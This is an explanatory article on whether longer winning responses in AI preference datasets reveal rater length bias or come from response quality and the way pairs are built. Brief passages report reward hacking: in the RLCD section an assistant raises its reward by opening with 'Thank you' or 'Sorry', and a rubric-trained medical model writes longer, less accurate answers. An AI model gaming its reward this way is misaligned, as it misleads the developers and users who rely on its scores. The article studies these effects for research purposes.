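Error asymmetry can also come from using length sensibly, as with the earlier rater who picked the longer response only when unsure. Signal detection theory, a model of decisions from noisy evidence, measures separately how well people distinguish two possibilities and how much they lean toward one. *Affective Bias Through the Lens of Signal Detection Theory* (Locke and Robinson, 2021) explains that the best decision-maker leans toward the more likely possibility. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best lean is ln(p / (1 − p)) / d′, where p is the probability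 of the more likely possibility and d′ measures how well the person distinguishes the two.

A rater who has no lean and is right 75% of the time has a d′ of about 1.35. If the longer response is better in 70% of pairs, the lean toward it that maximizes accuracy is about 0.63, which raises aL to 0.90 and lowers aS to 0.52. This lean counts as length bias under the earlier definition, but it raises overall accuracy from 75% to 79%. It also raises the share of pairs in which the rater chooses the longer response from 60% to 78%.

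### How much the correlation should change anyone's mind

A reasonable objection is that the correlation is still some evidence of bias, even if it isn't proof. It can be. An observation should raise belief in a hypothesis when it is more likely under that hypothesis than under the alternatives, and the ratio of the two likelihoods sets the size of the change:

odds of bias afterwards = odds of bias before × P(pattern if biased) / P(pattern if unbiased)

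Suppose that in 95% of datasets, biased raters would choose the longer response in more than half of the pairs. Unbiased raters would also produce this pattern whenever longer responses are usually better, or whenever the way pairs are constructed puts longer text on the winning side. If either condition is common enough that unbiased raters produce the pattern in 90% of datasets, the pattern is only 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.06, times as likely with biased raters as with unbiased ones. Seeing it would raise a 50% estimate of the probability of bias to about 51%.

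Knowing the exact share can help more, but a share above 50% is not always evidence of bias. Suppose that unbiased raters would produce a share between 50% and 70%, with every value equally likely. Raters with the same average accuracy and an error asymmetry of 20 points would produce shares 10 points higher, from 60% to 80%. A share of 65% is equally likely from either group, so it should not change anyone's belief. A share of 75% could come only from the biased raters, and a share of 55% only from the unbiased ones, even though longer responses would still win more often than they lose.

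Finding the same pattern in more datasets also adds little evidence of bias. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* found longer chosen responses across 14 datasets, but if longer responses are generally better, that one fact explains all 14 results. Applying the ratio of 0.95 / 0.90 fourteen times would raise a belief of 50% to 68% only if the datasets were independent tests.

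The correlation is strong evidence only when an analyst has shown that the rival explanations are unlikely. If careful checking shows that the longer response is better in exactly half of the pairs and that nobody filtered the pairs by length or outcome, raters whose errors favoured neither longer nor shorter responses would choose the longer one in 60% or more of 1,000 independent comparisons less than once in a billion times. An analyst who saw such a share could be confident that the raters' errors favoured longer responses, but would still have to find out whether length caused those errors.

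## When longer responses are better

Let p be the fraction of pairs in which the longer response is better. It is high when prompts call for long answers, and when the short responses in a dataset tend to be failures.

### What long responses include and short ones leave out

In medicine, a good answer often has many parts. In *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave AI models laboratory reports and scored the responses against criteria written by physicians. A response earns points for picking out the relevant results, doing any calculation, stating the medical rule that applies and naming its source, applying the rule to the patient, and recommending what to do. A one-line response with the right recommendation would earn points only for the recommendation. Steps and sources also let a doctor check the conclusion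 without redoing the work.

The researchers then asked two models for concise, ordinary and detailed responses to the same 406 cases. The median length rose from about 500 characters to 1,900 for one model and from 820 to 2,500 for the other, and the scores rose too. Length and quality can be even more closely linked when a developer writes one response to be better than another. In the legal drafts of Yang and colleagues, the draft meant to be better was longer in 99.3% of comparisons.

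A response can also be short because the model stopped early, skipped part of the question, refused, or said only that opinions differ. *MDIA* (2026), a study of a medical question-answering system, used HealthBench Professional, an OpenAI test set that scores answers against rubrics (lists of criteria, each worth points). It reports that answers under 2,000 characters had the lowest average score, 0.47, because they left out required content. Answers of 4,000 to 5,000 characters averaged 0.71.

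The evidence on refusals is mixed. Chen and colleagues found that responses with refusal or disclaimer language were rated 2.14 points lower, though the difference was smaller in conversations about controversial topics. In the medical comparisons of *Preferred, Not Safer*, 5.1% of the shorter responses contained refusals, compared with 1.6% of the longer ones, but refusals explained almost none of the clinicians' choices. Oprea and Bâra found that refusals hardly distinguished chosen from rejected responses in HH-RLHF. Part of that dataset is about harmlessness, so a refusal may sometimes have been the better response.

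Refusals alone are unlikely to explain a large tendency for raters to choose the longer response. Suppose that one pair in twenty contains a short refusal and a longer answer, and that raters choose the answer in 90% of those pairs and the longer response in half of the others. They would then choose the longer response in only 52% of all pairs.

### More information or only more text

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* tries to separate length from the information that comes with it. GPT-4 answered 805 prompts normally and again under various instructions, then judged each new answer against the normal one. An answer of equal quality should win half the time. Concise answers won 16% of the time and detailed ones 66%. Twenty-five technology professionals and researchers gave similar verdicts, with concise answers winning 11% of the time and detailed ones 62%.

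The researchers explain these results with two quantities. Desirability is the probability that a judge accepts a response, given such things as its correctness, consistency and tone, but not its length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, which they estimate with entropy, roughly a measure of how varied the text is. They assume that:

quality ∝ desirability + information mass

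A response pasted three times is longer than the original but contains no more information, and the repetition makes it less desirable, so it should lose, as it did. A concise answer should also lose to the original because it leaves information out.

Assuming that the two parts add can change which answer scores higher. Suppose a correct answer scores 5 for desirability and 2 for information, while a detailed but wrong one scores 1 and 7. Adding the scores puts the wrong answer ahead, 8 to 7. Multiplying them may be more realistic, because detail is of little use in an answer that nobody should trust, and it puts the correct answer ahead, 10 to 7. The experiments mostly changed one part while holding the other roughly steady, and both formulas predict the results.

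Entropy also doesn't measure whether the information is true or useful. The researchers had GPT-4 write answers in five length ranges and compared them with its normal answers, which averaged 364 words:

| Average length in words | Average entropy | Win rate against normal answers |
|---|---|---|
| 146 | 0.506 | 21% |
| 355 | 0.576 | 47% |
| 541 | 0.605 | 63% |
| 708 | 0.622 | 71% |
| 913 | 0.635 | 67% |

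As answers grew from 708 to 913 words, entropy kept rising but the win rate fell. The researchers suggest that very long answers are less consistent, which would mean that length also affects desirability.

The theory is mainly about GPT-4 as a judge. Llama 3 8B, a much smaller judge, was considerably more favourable to the pasted copies, and the human comparisons did not include those copies. Human raters may choose detailed answers for the reasons described in the theory, but the experiments don't establish that.

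### When the shorter response is better

Some questions need only a short answer. In one example from the same paper, the question was whether a tweet is offensive. GPT-4 preferred an answer of well over 500 words, while the human participants preferred a much shorter one. Padding makes an answer to any question worse for the reader.

When a task sets a strict length limit, a single extra word can be an error, however useful it is. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026), a paper on automatic grading, includes a task that calls for exactly three bullet points of no more than six words each. A program can detect a seventh word in a bullet without judging the content.

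Longer responses also have more room for mistakes. If each claim is right 98% of the time, independently of the others, a response with five claims has a 90% chance of having no errors, while one with thirty has a 55% chance. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, clinicians found accuracy failures in 24% of ratings for shorter responses and 50% for longer ones. However, longer case descriptions also had more failures, so part of the difference may be due to hard cases that lead to long responses.

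In a dataset that mixes these kinds of prompts, p is an average. If p were 0.9 for requests to explain a diagnosis and 0.2 for requests with a word limit, the overall figure would depend on how many of each the dataset contains.

### A correlation that disappears between writers

*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (Lin, 2026) shows how easily a link between length and merit can be mistaken for a preference for length. In this study, two AI models, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, answered 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The same six model setups then graded the answers, using the official answers and marking criteria where the examiners had published them.

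Among answers to the same question, longer ones tended to score higher. For each of the six judges, the median rank correlation between length and score was between +0.60 and +0.74. (A rank correlation is +1 when the order by length matches the order by score, and 0 when the two orders are unrelated.) But Sonnet's answers were about 2.3 times as long as Luna's, roughly 520 characters against 230, and the two models had almost the same average score, 0.875 and 0.868 of full marks.

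These two findings can both be true, although they seem to conflict. In an invented example, a question has three points to cover, worth one mark each. A terse writer uses 115 characters per point and a wordy writer uses 260, and each writes three answers.

| Points covered and marks earned | Terse writer | Wordy writer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 115 characters | 260 characters |
| 2 | 230 characters | 520 characters |
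| 3 | 345 characters | 780 characters |

1. Each writer's longer answers cover more points, so they earn more marks.
2. In order of length, the six answers earn 1, 2, 1, 3, 2 and 3 marks. The rank correlation between length and marks is +0.72.
3. Both writers average 2 marks, although the wordy writer's answers average 520 characters and the terse writer's 230. The extra characters per point earn nothing.

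The judge in the example counts points and ignores length, but an analyst who saw only the +0.72 might conclude that the judge rewards length.

Lin explains the real results the same way. Answers that cover more of what the question asks for are longer and better, while a wordier style adds length but no marks. Luna's scores support this, since they rose from 0.790 to 0.934 with more reasoning effort while its answers stayed about the same length. But Lin did not test the explanation by adding text that covered nothing new. The equal averages rule out a reward for length only if the two models' answers were equally good. If Sonnet's were slightly worse, a small bonus for length could have hidden the difference, and no human marked the answers to check.

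*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of AI judges on medical questions, found that doubling the length of an answer was associated with a rubric score 0.59 higher, after accounting for which model wrote it. This adjustment sets aside differences between models and compares each model's longer answers with its own shorter ones. A model's longer answers also tend to cover more, so the result can't show whether the judges rewarded length or coverage.

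Lin's result is about grading against a rubric, not about which responses raters prefer. When Lin removed the marking criteria but kept the official answers, the grades hardly changed. When Lin removed the official answers too, the judges agreed much less and their scores rose by an average of 7.4% of full marks. People who compare two chatbot responses usually have no official answer, so they may still reward length even if these judges did not.

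### Length as an intended result

Developers sometimes want qualities that are likely to make responses longer. *From Normative Frameworks to Alignment Data* (Sencar, Beka and colleagues, 2026) describes training data for a model meant to reason within Islamic ethical, theological and legal traditions. Over about a year, seven experts looked for prompts that existing models handled badly, and wrote or selected better responses. They wanted responses to give context, distinguish scholarly consensus from disagreement, and avoid oversimplifying.

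The researchers trained three versions of a model: a baseline without the new data, one with the experts' responses, and one with those responses plus preference pairs. Three senior experts then compared the versions' answers to 150 new prompts without knowing which version had produced each answer. They preferred the version trained on the experts' responses in 51.3% of judgments and the baseline in 14.4%. The rest were ties or cases where both answers failed. They also preferred the version trained with preference pairs to the baseline, by 45.8% to 12.7%.

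The two preferred versions averaged 340 and 335 words per answer, against 152 for the baseline. The paper gives the ratio as about 2.7, but these averages make it 2.2. A few very long answers raise the 340-word average, so the gap between medians is smaller: 260 words against the baseline's 151, a ratio of 1.7.

The preferred versions were more likely to win the longer their answers were relative to the baseline's. The correlation between the length difference and winning was 0.355 for the version without preference pairs and 0.245 for the version with them. Squaring these correlations shows that about 13% and 6% of the variation in outcomes is associated with the length difference.

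Sencar and colleagues say that the greater length may partly reflect the intended effect of the training. This is plausible because their evaluation guidelines list factual correctness first and completeness fourth, and don't mention length. The experts also found that many weak answers were oversimplified or evasive, or needlessly refused to answer the question. But the researchers accept that they can't rule out a separate preference for wordiness.

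All three expert judges favoured the new versions overall, but they often disagreed about individual answers. Their Fleiss' kappa was only 0.142, where 0 means they agree no more than chance would predict and 1 means they agree completely. They had also helped to develop the standard they were applying.

### The objection that this is circular

This defence of raters is circular if an answer counts as better because the experts chose it. In that case, "the longer answer won because it was better" only means that the longer answer won. But showing that the longer answers were not better also requires a standard other than the raters' choices, and the correlation between length and preference doesn't provide one.

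Asking the same raters for separate scores helps a little. The clinicians in *Preferred, Not Safer* chose between two responses and also scored each one on several criteria. In 39% of 5,164 comparisons, the chosen response scored no higher for accuracy than the rejected one, and in 46% it scored no higher for harmlessness. Most of these were ties. The chosen response scored lower for accuracy in only 2% of comparisons and lower for harmlessness in only 4%. When two responses tie on accuracy, a clinician can reasonably choose the more complete one. The paper counts completeness as a "surface" feature, along with length and clarity. Its finding that surface features explain slightly more of the choices than accuracy and harmlessness do is therefore not evidence that clinicians favoured length for its own sake. The scores also may not be independent of the choices, because a clinician who likes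 a response overall may score it generously on everything.

An independent standard has to come from somewhere else, and the main candidates are checkable answers, expert rubrics and task outcomes.

Grading checkable answers depends least on opinion, but it covers only part of what makes a response good. In the medical benchmark from Zhao and colleagues, ten models each answered between 311 and 318 of 319 multiple-choice questions correctly. On open-ended cases based on laboratory reports, the same models earned only 18% to 45% of the available points. The two formats differ in more than difficulty, but the multiple-choice results are clearly a poor measure of how well a model explains a case and supports its advice. Explanation and support tend to make a good response longer.

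Expert rubrics can measure explanation and evidence, but they tend to reward responses for what they include. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, classified 12,956 rubric items and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded a response for containing something, while only 8.6% depended on claims being correct or on leaving something out. Listing the facts that an answer should include is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead or ramble.

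The researchers trained a small model to score well on medical rubrics, and its answers became much longer. AI judges that used the rubrics preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, while AI judges without the rubrics preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. The judges without rubrics rated the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. These judges may have biases of their own, so the result shows that the two standards conflict but not which is right. Training on rubrics doesn't always lengthen answers. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), another study of medical models, it reduced the average answer from 683 tokens to 364.

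A rubric that favours inclusion could hide rater bias. In the earlier table, choosing the longer response in 60% of pairs was consistent with unbiased raters if the longer response was better in 70% of pairs, and with biased raters if it was better in 50%. If a rubric gave 70% when the true figure was 50%, the biased raters would look unbiased.

Some developers correct for this by deducting points for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), which describes a medical model, gives the adjustment for HealthBench Professional:

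adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length in characters − 2,000)

The length adjustment subtracts 2.94 points, on a 100-point scale, for every 1,000 characters beyond 2,000. Before the adjustment, Claude Opus 5 scored 67.9 and GPT-5.6 Sol 62.4. After it, they scored 57.8 and 59.1, so the order reversed. Which model gives better answers therefore depends on how large the deduction for length should be, which the physicians' criteria don't specify.

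**Task outcomes**, such as whether the program runs, the student understands, or the patient gets the right treatment, come closest to what most users want. Neither medical rubric study measures them. Zhao and colleagues say that their scores do not establish clinical effectiveness, and *Preferred, Not Safer* describes rubric scores as proxies for clinical quality. Outcomes are slow to observe and depend on much besides the response. If fuller instructions raised the share of users who fixed a problem from 60% to 65%, researchers would need about 1,500 users for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They would then know which version works better on average, but not which response was better in each preference pair. Outcomes are also a poor standard for questions people ask out of curiosity.

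## How the selection of pairs makes chosen responses longer

The way a developer produces, selects, filters and labels pairs can make longer responses win more often than they lose, even if they are no better and raters ignore length. In 2023, Singhal and colleagues measured how often the chosen response was the longer one in three datasets, and the share was largest in the one that had no raters.

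| Dataset | Task | What decided the label | Chosen-longer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | Long answers to open questions | Human comparisons | 55.7% |
| Stack | Technical questions | Upvotes | 59.6% |
| RLCD | Conversations with an assistant | Which of two prompts the model received | 63.1% |

Subtracting one dataset's share from another's doesn't measure human bias, because the tasks differ too much. For example, responses average 45 tokens in RLCD and 236 in Stack. Raters could be responsible for all or none of WebGPT's 5.7 points above one half. But the RLCD result shows that a skew larger than WebGPT's can arise without humans judging the responses.

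### Labels fixed before anyone writes the response

*RLCD* (Yang, Klein and colleagues, 2023) created preference pairs without the cost of raters. For the helpfulness data, a language model received the same conversation twice, once ending with a note that the assistant was "giving a helpful response" and once with a note that it was "giving an unhelpful response". A program then marked the response to the "helpful" version as chosen.

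They kept the two notes as similar as possible so that the responses would differ mainly in helpfulness. But a model prompted to be unhelpful may write less, which would explain the 63.1%. A similar side effect appeared in their harmlessness data. When the notes mentioned politeness, the assistant they trained on the pairs soon learned to raise its reward by opening with "Thank you" or "Sorry", so they removed many of those mentions.

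Some developers create a length skew on purpose. *Assessing LLM Reasoning Steps via Principal Knowledge Grounding* (2025) describes two rules for building pairs from a model's solutions to problems with known answers. The first takes the longest correct solution as chosen and the shortest incorrect one as rejected. The second takes the shortest correct solution of at least 100 tokens as chosen. If the correct solutions to a problem have 120, 200 and 310 tokens, the chosen response has 310 tokens under the first rule and 120 under the second. The chosen response is correct under both rules, so the difference in length comes only from the developer's choice of rule.

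### A wordy strong model against a terse weak one

Many datasets pair responses from different models. *UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used 17 models, from GPT-4 down to small open models such as Alpaca-7B. For each of about 64,000 prompts, four models drawn at random wrote answers, which GPT-4 scored for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. OpenAI's GPT models scored best on all four criteria, and larger models generally scored higher than smaller ones. If the better models also tend to write longer responses, longer responses will win more often even if the judge ignores length.

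Cui and colleagues included models of several sizes from the same family in UltraFeedback so that one style of writing would appear in both good and bad answers. This accounts for length only if the large and small models in a family write answers of similar length. The dataset's chosen responses are still longer on average than its rejected ones.

One of their published examples is a question about when to take vitamin D. Falcon-40B answered in 46 words and GPT-4 in 100. The judge scored Falcon-40B's answer 3 out of 5 for instruction-following and GPT-4's answer 4, and said that both lacked detail. The winning answer was longer, but it also came from the stronger model and contained more information, so we can't tell from this pair whether length by itself affected the score.

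Human-labelled datasets can have the same problem. In Wang, Zeng and colleagues' *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), people compared 40,476 pairs of responses, each pair written by two different models. When discussing tests for reward models, the paper warns that using different models "can create style biases". It praises RM-Bench, a test set where GPT-4o writes the chosen response to a chat prompt and the rejected response is a copy with errors inserted, sometimes by changing a single word, so the two are almost the same length.

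In *WikiPersonas*, Tang, Akyürek and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem by having one model write all the responses. For each prompt, they generated 50 candidates, kept the 20 that a general-purpose reward model scored most similarly, and selected four that differed in content. GPT-4 then picked the one that a particular famous person would prefer. The chosen and rejected responses had similar average lengths.

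GPT-4 also labelled UltraFeedback, where chosen responses are longer, so using GPT-4 as the judge doesn't always produce a length gap. The difference could come from how the pairs were constructed, but it could also come from the task, because guessing a celebrity's tastes is different from scoring quality. When GPT-4 judged on behalf of AI professors, it did tend to choose longer responses. Tang and colleagues suggest that it assumed professors like detail.

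### Picking two responses from several

Cui and colleagues' UltraFeedback has four scored responses per prompt, which developers have to turn into pairs before they can train on them in the usual way. In *Zephyr*, Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) marked the response with the highest average score as chosen and picked one of the other three at random as rejected. They picked at random instead of always using the lowest-scoring response because they wanted more variety and a harder training task. According to *Helpful or Safe?*, developers widely use a version of UltraFeedback with a single verdict per prompt.

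The length gap depends on how a developer picks the pair. Suppose the best of four responses averages 330 words, the second 310, the third 290 and the worst 270.

| Pairing rule | Average length difference |
|---|---|
| Pick any two at random and mark the better one as chosen | +33 words |
| Pair the best with one of the other three at random | +40 words |
| Pair the best with the worst | +60 words |

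The share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer also depends on the rule, even though all three rules use the same responses and scores. If scores and lengths are normally distributed with a correlation of 0.3, the share is about 60% under the first rule, 62% under the second and 67% under the third.

A developer can also select responses before any rater sees them. WebGPT searches the web to answer questions. Its developers sometimes generated many answers and used a reward model to pick the best, a method called best-of-n or rejection sampling. According to *WebGPT* (2021), people preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the same model 68% of the time. The comparison data came mainly from these two methods.

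Answers selected for a high reward score can easily be longer than average. Singhal and colleagues trained their own reward model on the WebGPT data, and its scores had an average correlation of 0.72 with length among eight answers to the same question. Taking the longest of the eight raised the average length from 100 tokens to 141. Given the correlation, taking the highest-scoring answer would raise it to roughly 130.

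Suppose that every WebGPT pair matched a best-of-64 answer against a single one, that the best-of-64 answer was longer in 66% of pairs, and that raters preferred it 68% of the time whether or not it was longer. The chosen answer would then be longer in (0.66 × 0.68) + (0.34 × 0.32) = 56% of pairs, almost exactly the share Singhal and colleagues found. A human-labelled dataset could therefore reach WebGPT's share without length influencing anyone's choice, though this is not an estimate of what happened, because the real dataset is a mixture.

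### Votes and posting time

The Stanford Human Preferences dataset (SHP) contains 385,563 pairs of Reddit comments, labelled by votes. According to the dataset card that accompanies the data, earlier comments tend to get higher scores because more people see them. The researchers therefore kept only pairs in which the later comment scored higher despite having less exposure.

This rule can create a length skew by itself. Suppose that voters ignore length and that the later comment is longer in 60% of pairs, because long comments take more time to write. The rule keeps only pairs in which the later comment was chosen, so the chosen comment is longer in 60% of the pairs it keeps.

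Without such a rule, chosen responses could skew shorter, because the earliest answers would get the most exposure and might also be the shortest. Interpreting Stack's 59.6% would require knowing how posting time affected its upvotes.

Reddit also shows users the current score before they vote, and according to the card, a high score attracts further votes. The first few voters can therefore strongly influence the result, and 500 votes for a comment are not necessarily 500 independent judgments.

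Popular posts can also dominate the count. The researchers collected up to 50 comments per post, enough to make 1,225 pairs, although far fewer meet all the conditions. Suppose one long comment beats 20 shorter ones under the same post, while 20 other posts supply one pair each and the longer comment wins half of those. The longer comment then wins 30 of the 40 pairs, or 75%. If each post counts once, the longer comment wins in 11 of 21 posts, or 52%.

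### Ties, narrow wins and length limits

After collecting labels, developers often drop the pairs that seem least informative. Wang and colleagues had three to five people rate each pair from −3 (the first response was much better) to +3 (the second was much better), without allowing 0. They kept the three ratings that agreed most and dropped the pair if those three differed by more than two points. Otherwise, they rounded the average of the three to a whole number.

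If the three ratings are +1, +1 and −1, two of the three people preferred the second response, but the average of 0.33 rounds to 0, so the pair counts as a tie. Wang and colleagues published these ties but did not train their reward models on them, so the raters' choices in these pairs did not affect the models.

The SHP card suggests using only pairs in which the winning comment scored well above the losing one, for example twice as high. Cui and colleagues applied a cutoff ratio of two when they added SHP to their reward model's training data. They also used at most five pairs per post, which limits the influence of popular posts.

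Dropping narrow wins can considerably change the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 pairs are clear wins and the longer response wins 70% of them, perhaps because the shorter one often leaves out something obvious. In the other 600, the responses are nearly equal in quality and the longer one wins half the time. Dropping those 600 pairs raises the share from 58% to 70%. If the clear wins were mostly cases where a short, correct response beat a long, wrong one, the same filter would lower the share.

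Length limits also remove pairs that contain very long comments. The SHP dataset card recommends fitting each example into 512 tokens by shortening the original post, and skipping the example if the comments still make it too long. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 pairs contain a very long comment, which is chosen 80% of the time, and that the longer comment is chosen in half of the other 800. If the limit removes those 200 pairs, the share of pairs in which the longer comment is chosen falls from 56% to 50%.

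A limit on response length can instead lower the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer. A response that reaches the limit may stop mid-sentence, and it is then likely to be both the longer response in its pair and the worse one. Raising the limit would let the model finish these responses, so the share could rise without any change in the raters.

### Later rounds of collection

Developers often collect preferences in rounds and use each round to train the model that writes responses for the next. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones et al., 2022) describes three batches of data behind HH-RLHF. Responses in the first batch came from the initial models. For the second, early reward models selected responses from several samples. Responses in the third came from models that were retrained about once a week. The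 two responses in a comparison could come from the same model or from different ones.

Training can make responses much longer. In experiments by Singhal and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised the average response length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD. If a later round compared the new WebGPT model with the old one, the new model's response would nearly always be longer. AI judges preferred the new model's response 58% of the time. If the new response were longer in 95% of pairs and won 58% of the time whether or not it was longer, the chosen response would be longer in 57% of pairs.

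If both responses come from the new model, both are longer, and the share of pairs in which the chosen response is longer need not change. The mean length difference can still grow, because a 5% gap is 5 tokens when the shorter response has 100 tokens and 11.5 when it has 230. An analyst who tracked only the difference in tokens could therefore mistake longer text for a stronger preference for longer responses.

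A skew toward longer chosen responses can also carry over from one round of data collection to the next. If first-round raters favour length, the next assistant can end up writing more. The same could happen if the first round paired a wordy strong model with a terse weak one. By the third round, the data may no longer show which of these caused the skew.

### Pooling pairs from different sources

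A dataset can have a clear length skew even when length affects none of the choices. Suppose 1,000 pairs each contain one response from a strong model and one from a weak model. The strong model's response is longer in 900 pairs, and it is chosen 80% of the time regardless of which response is longer.

| | Strong model's response is longer | Weak model's response is longer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
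| Pairs | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Strong model wins | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Weak model wins | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Longer response wins | 720 | 20 | 740 |

The earlier formula, with the strong model's response in place of the better one, gives a chosen-longer share of 74%, or 740 of 1,000 pairs. If we add 1,000 pairs in which both responses come from the same model and the longer one wins 500 times, the share falls to 62%, or 1,240 of 2,000 pairs.

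An analyst who has only the texts and labels sees that the chosen response is longer in 62% of pairs and may suspect the raters of length bias. Splitting the pairs by source model shows that the entire skew comes from comparisons between the two models. The strong model wins 80% of these whether its response is longer (720 of 900) or shorter (80 of 100), so writing more did not help it win.

The result would look different if length were associated with winning for some reason other than the source. Suppose the strong model won 76% of the pairs in which it wrote more but only 44% of those in which it wrote less. The longer response would then win 684 + 56 = 740 pairs, the same 74%. Splitting the pairs by source distinguishes the two cases but doesn't explain the drop from 76% to 44%. Raters might favour length, or the strong model's unusually short responses might be refusals or unfinished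 answers.

*Skewed Score* (2025), a statistical framework for checking AI graders, uses a regression to separate the effect of length from the effect of which models are compared. The regression includes a baseline win rate for each pairing of models and a separate term for how the chance of winning changes with the length difference. Estimating length weights within same-model pairs uses the same idea.

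*On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection* (2026) reports a misleading pooled result, though for individual training examples instead of preference pairs. It examines filters that keep the responses a language model finds most predictable. Longer responses tended to get higher predictability scores, yet the filters appeared to favour short ones, because the responses they kept averaged about 9,800 tokens and the ones they dropped about 15,400. The paper attributes this contradiction to the length of individual reasoning steps. One of the four models that wrote the responses used longer steps, and even its lowest average score was above the highest from any other model.

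Pooling comparisons can also hide a length preference. In *Online LLM Personalization from Pairwise Preferences Across Users* (2026), an AI judge compared answers written in the styles of different personas, one of which was concise. Across all comparisons, the longer answer won between 44% and 52% of the time. When the researchers held the pair of personas and the student profile fixed, the judge leaned slightly toward shorter answers. A one-standard-deviation increase in relative length lowered an even chance of winning to about 46% to 48%.

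The average length gap in HH-RLHF is only 16 characters, but its raters might still prefer longer responses, because Bai and colleagues gave them opposite instructions in the dataset's two parts. For helpfulness, raters picked the better response. For harmlessness, they tried to elicit harmful responses and picked the more harmful one, so the other became the chosen response. Suppose raters in both parts pick the longer response 60% of the time. The longer response is then the chosen one in 60% of helpfulness pairs and 40% of harmlessness pairs. About 70% of HH-RLHF is helpfulness data, so the combined share would be 54%, and with an even split it would be 50%.

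### What a dataset card should record

Splitting by source is possible only if the dataset's compilers recorded the source of each response. Stanford AIMS Lab's *UltraFeedback* page arranges the scores in a grid, with one row for each of the 17 models and one column for each of 63,932 prompts. About 24% of the cells contain a score, as expected when four of 17 models answer each prompt. An analyst can use such a grid to see which models tend to win, then add response lengths to see whether those models also write more.

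For a full check, a dataset card needs to record:

- **The source of each response.** This means the exact model and version or, for human writing, an identifier for the author and the time of posting.
- **The sampling settings.** These include the system prompt, the temperature (which controls how random the output is) and the maximum length. Cui and colleagues added a randomly chosen principle to the system prompt for each response, so even two responses from the same model could have followed different instructions.
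- **The number of candidates.** The card should state how many responses the developer generated for each prompt and how they picked the two in the pair.
- **The labeller and the instructions.** Wang and colleagues asked raters to consider whether code had enough comments. Comments make code longer, so a preference for longer code may mean that raters followed the guidelines. Individual ratings are also more useful than a single verdict, because they show which ties and narrow wins the averaging produced.
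- **The filters.** For each one, the card should give the rule, the number of pairs it removed, and the chosen-longer share before and after.

Lambert notes that published work on rejection sampling gives few details about how to choose prompts or the reward model that selects responses. Without those details, an outsider can't tell whether a selected response is longer because the original model tends to write longer responses or because the reward model tends to pick them.

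Even with complete records, splitting the pairs by which model wrote more can leave too few to be informative. The 17 models in HelpSteer3-Preference can be matched in 136 ways, so the dataset has about 300 response pairs per matchup on average. If the stronger model wrote less in a tenth of them, its win rate when writing less would be based on only 30 pairs. A measured rate of 80% would then have a margin of error of about 14 percentage points.

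Records of how pairs were selected can also contain mistakes. The SHP card explains that the preferred comment must be the later one, and its field for the time between comments is consistent with that. But in its list of selection rules, the preferred comment is the one written "no later than" the other. The dataset includes both posting times, so an analyst can check which rule the researchers used.

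## Published readings of the correlation as human bias

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* surveyed 14 public datasets and found that chosen responses were longer than rejected ones. A chart caption in its appendix describes this pattern as "indicating a length bias in human preference labeling", which is the most direct published version of the inference that raters are biased toward length.

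The text around the chart is more careful. The researchers present the idea as their belief, write that people "may generally prefer more detailed responses", and warn that attributing human preference solely to length is "an oversimplification". Preferring detail is a taste and need not be an error. The caption also fits poorly with their main argument, that longer responses tend to win because they contain more information. The claim about people is a side point in a paper mostly about LLM judges, but anyone who looks only at the chart would take it for 14 measurements of human raters.

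### Who labelled the 14 datasets

The next appendix describes each dataset, and sorting them by the source of their labels gives a different picture.

| Source of the label | Datasets, as the survey names them | Number |
|---|---|---|
| People who compared two responses | WebgptCom, Lmsys | 2 |
| Votes on Reddit comments | SHP | 1 |
| Scores from GPT-4 | Ultrafeedback, Argilla | 2 |
| A reward model | Policy1.4b | 1 |
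| Apparently GPT-4, going by the name and description | ElixLatent | 1 |
| Human choices, but with GPT-4 text in place of the winners | AnthropicHH | 1 |
| No preference label, only human and ChatGPT answers to the same questions | HC3 | 1 |
| Not stated in the appendix | Helpsteer, Preference 700K, PreMix, Prometheus2, Combined | 5 |

The labellers of some datasets have to be inferred. The text under "Lmsys" describes Policy1.4b, and the text under "Policy1.4b" describes Prometheus2, but the Lmsys link contains the name of a set of human preferences from Arena. The appendix doesn't list who labelled UltraFeedback either, but Cui and colleagues, who built it, used GPT-4, and the Argilla dataset is a refined version of the same data.

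Three of the 14 datasets have known human labels and five have no stated labeller, so at most eight can support a claim about human labelling. The 14 are also not independent. Two are versions of UltraFeedback, and PreMix and Combined are both mixtures of other preference datasets, so the same pairs may appear more than once.

AnthropicHH is the easiest dataset to misread, because its name suggests the original HH-RLHF data. The survey used a "golden" version, in which Cai, Song and colleagues (2023) had replaced the winning responses with text from GPT-4. They wanted better winning responses to test *ULMA*, a training method that treats good and bad examples differently. The change makes sense for that purpose, but the raters never saw the responses now marked as chosen. If GPT-4 writes more than the older assistant did, the chosen responses will be longer regardless of what the raters preferred.

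HC3 does not label any answer as preferred. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *How Close is ChatGPT to Human Experts?*, collected human and ChatGPT answers to about 37,000 questions in English and Chinese. Anyone who includes HC3 in a chart of chosen and rejected responses has to decide which answers to mark as chosen. ChatGPT's answers are longer on average in both languages, so marking them as chosen produces a length skew, and marking the human answers as chosen reverses it.

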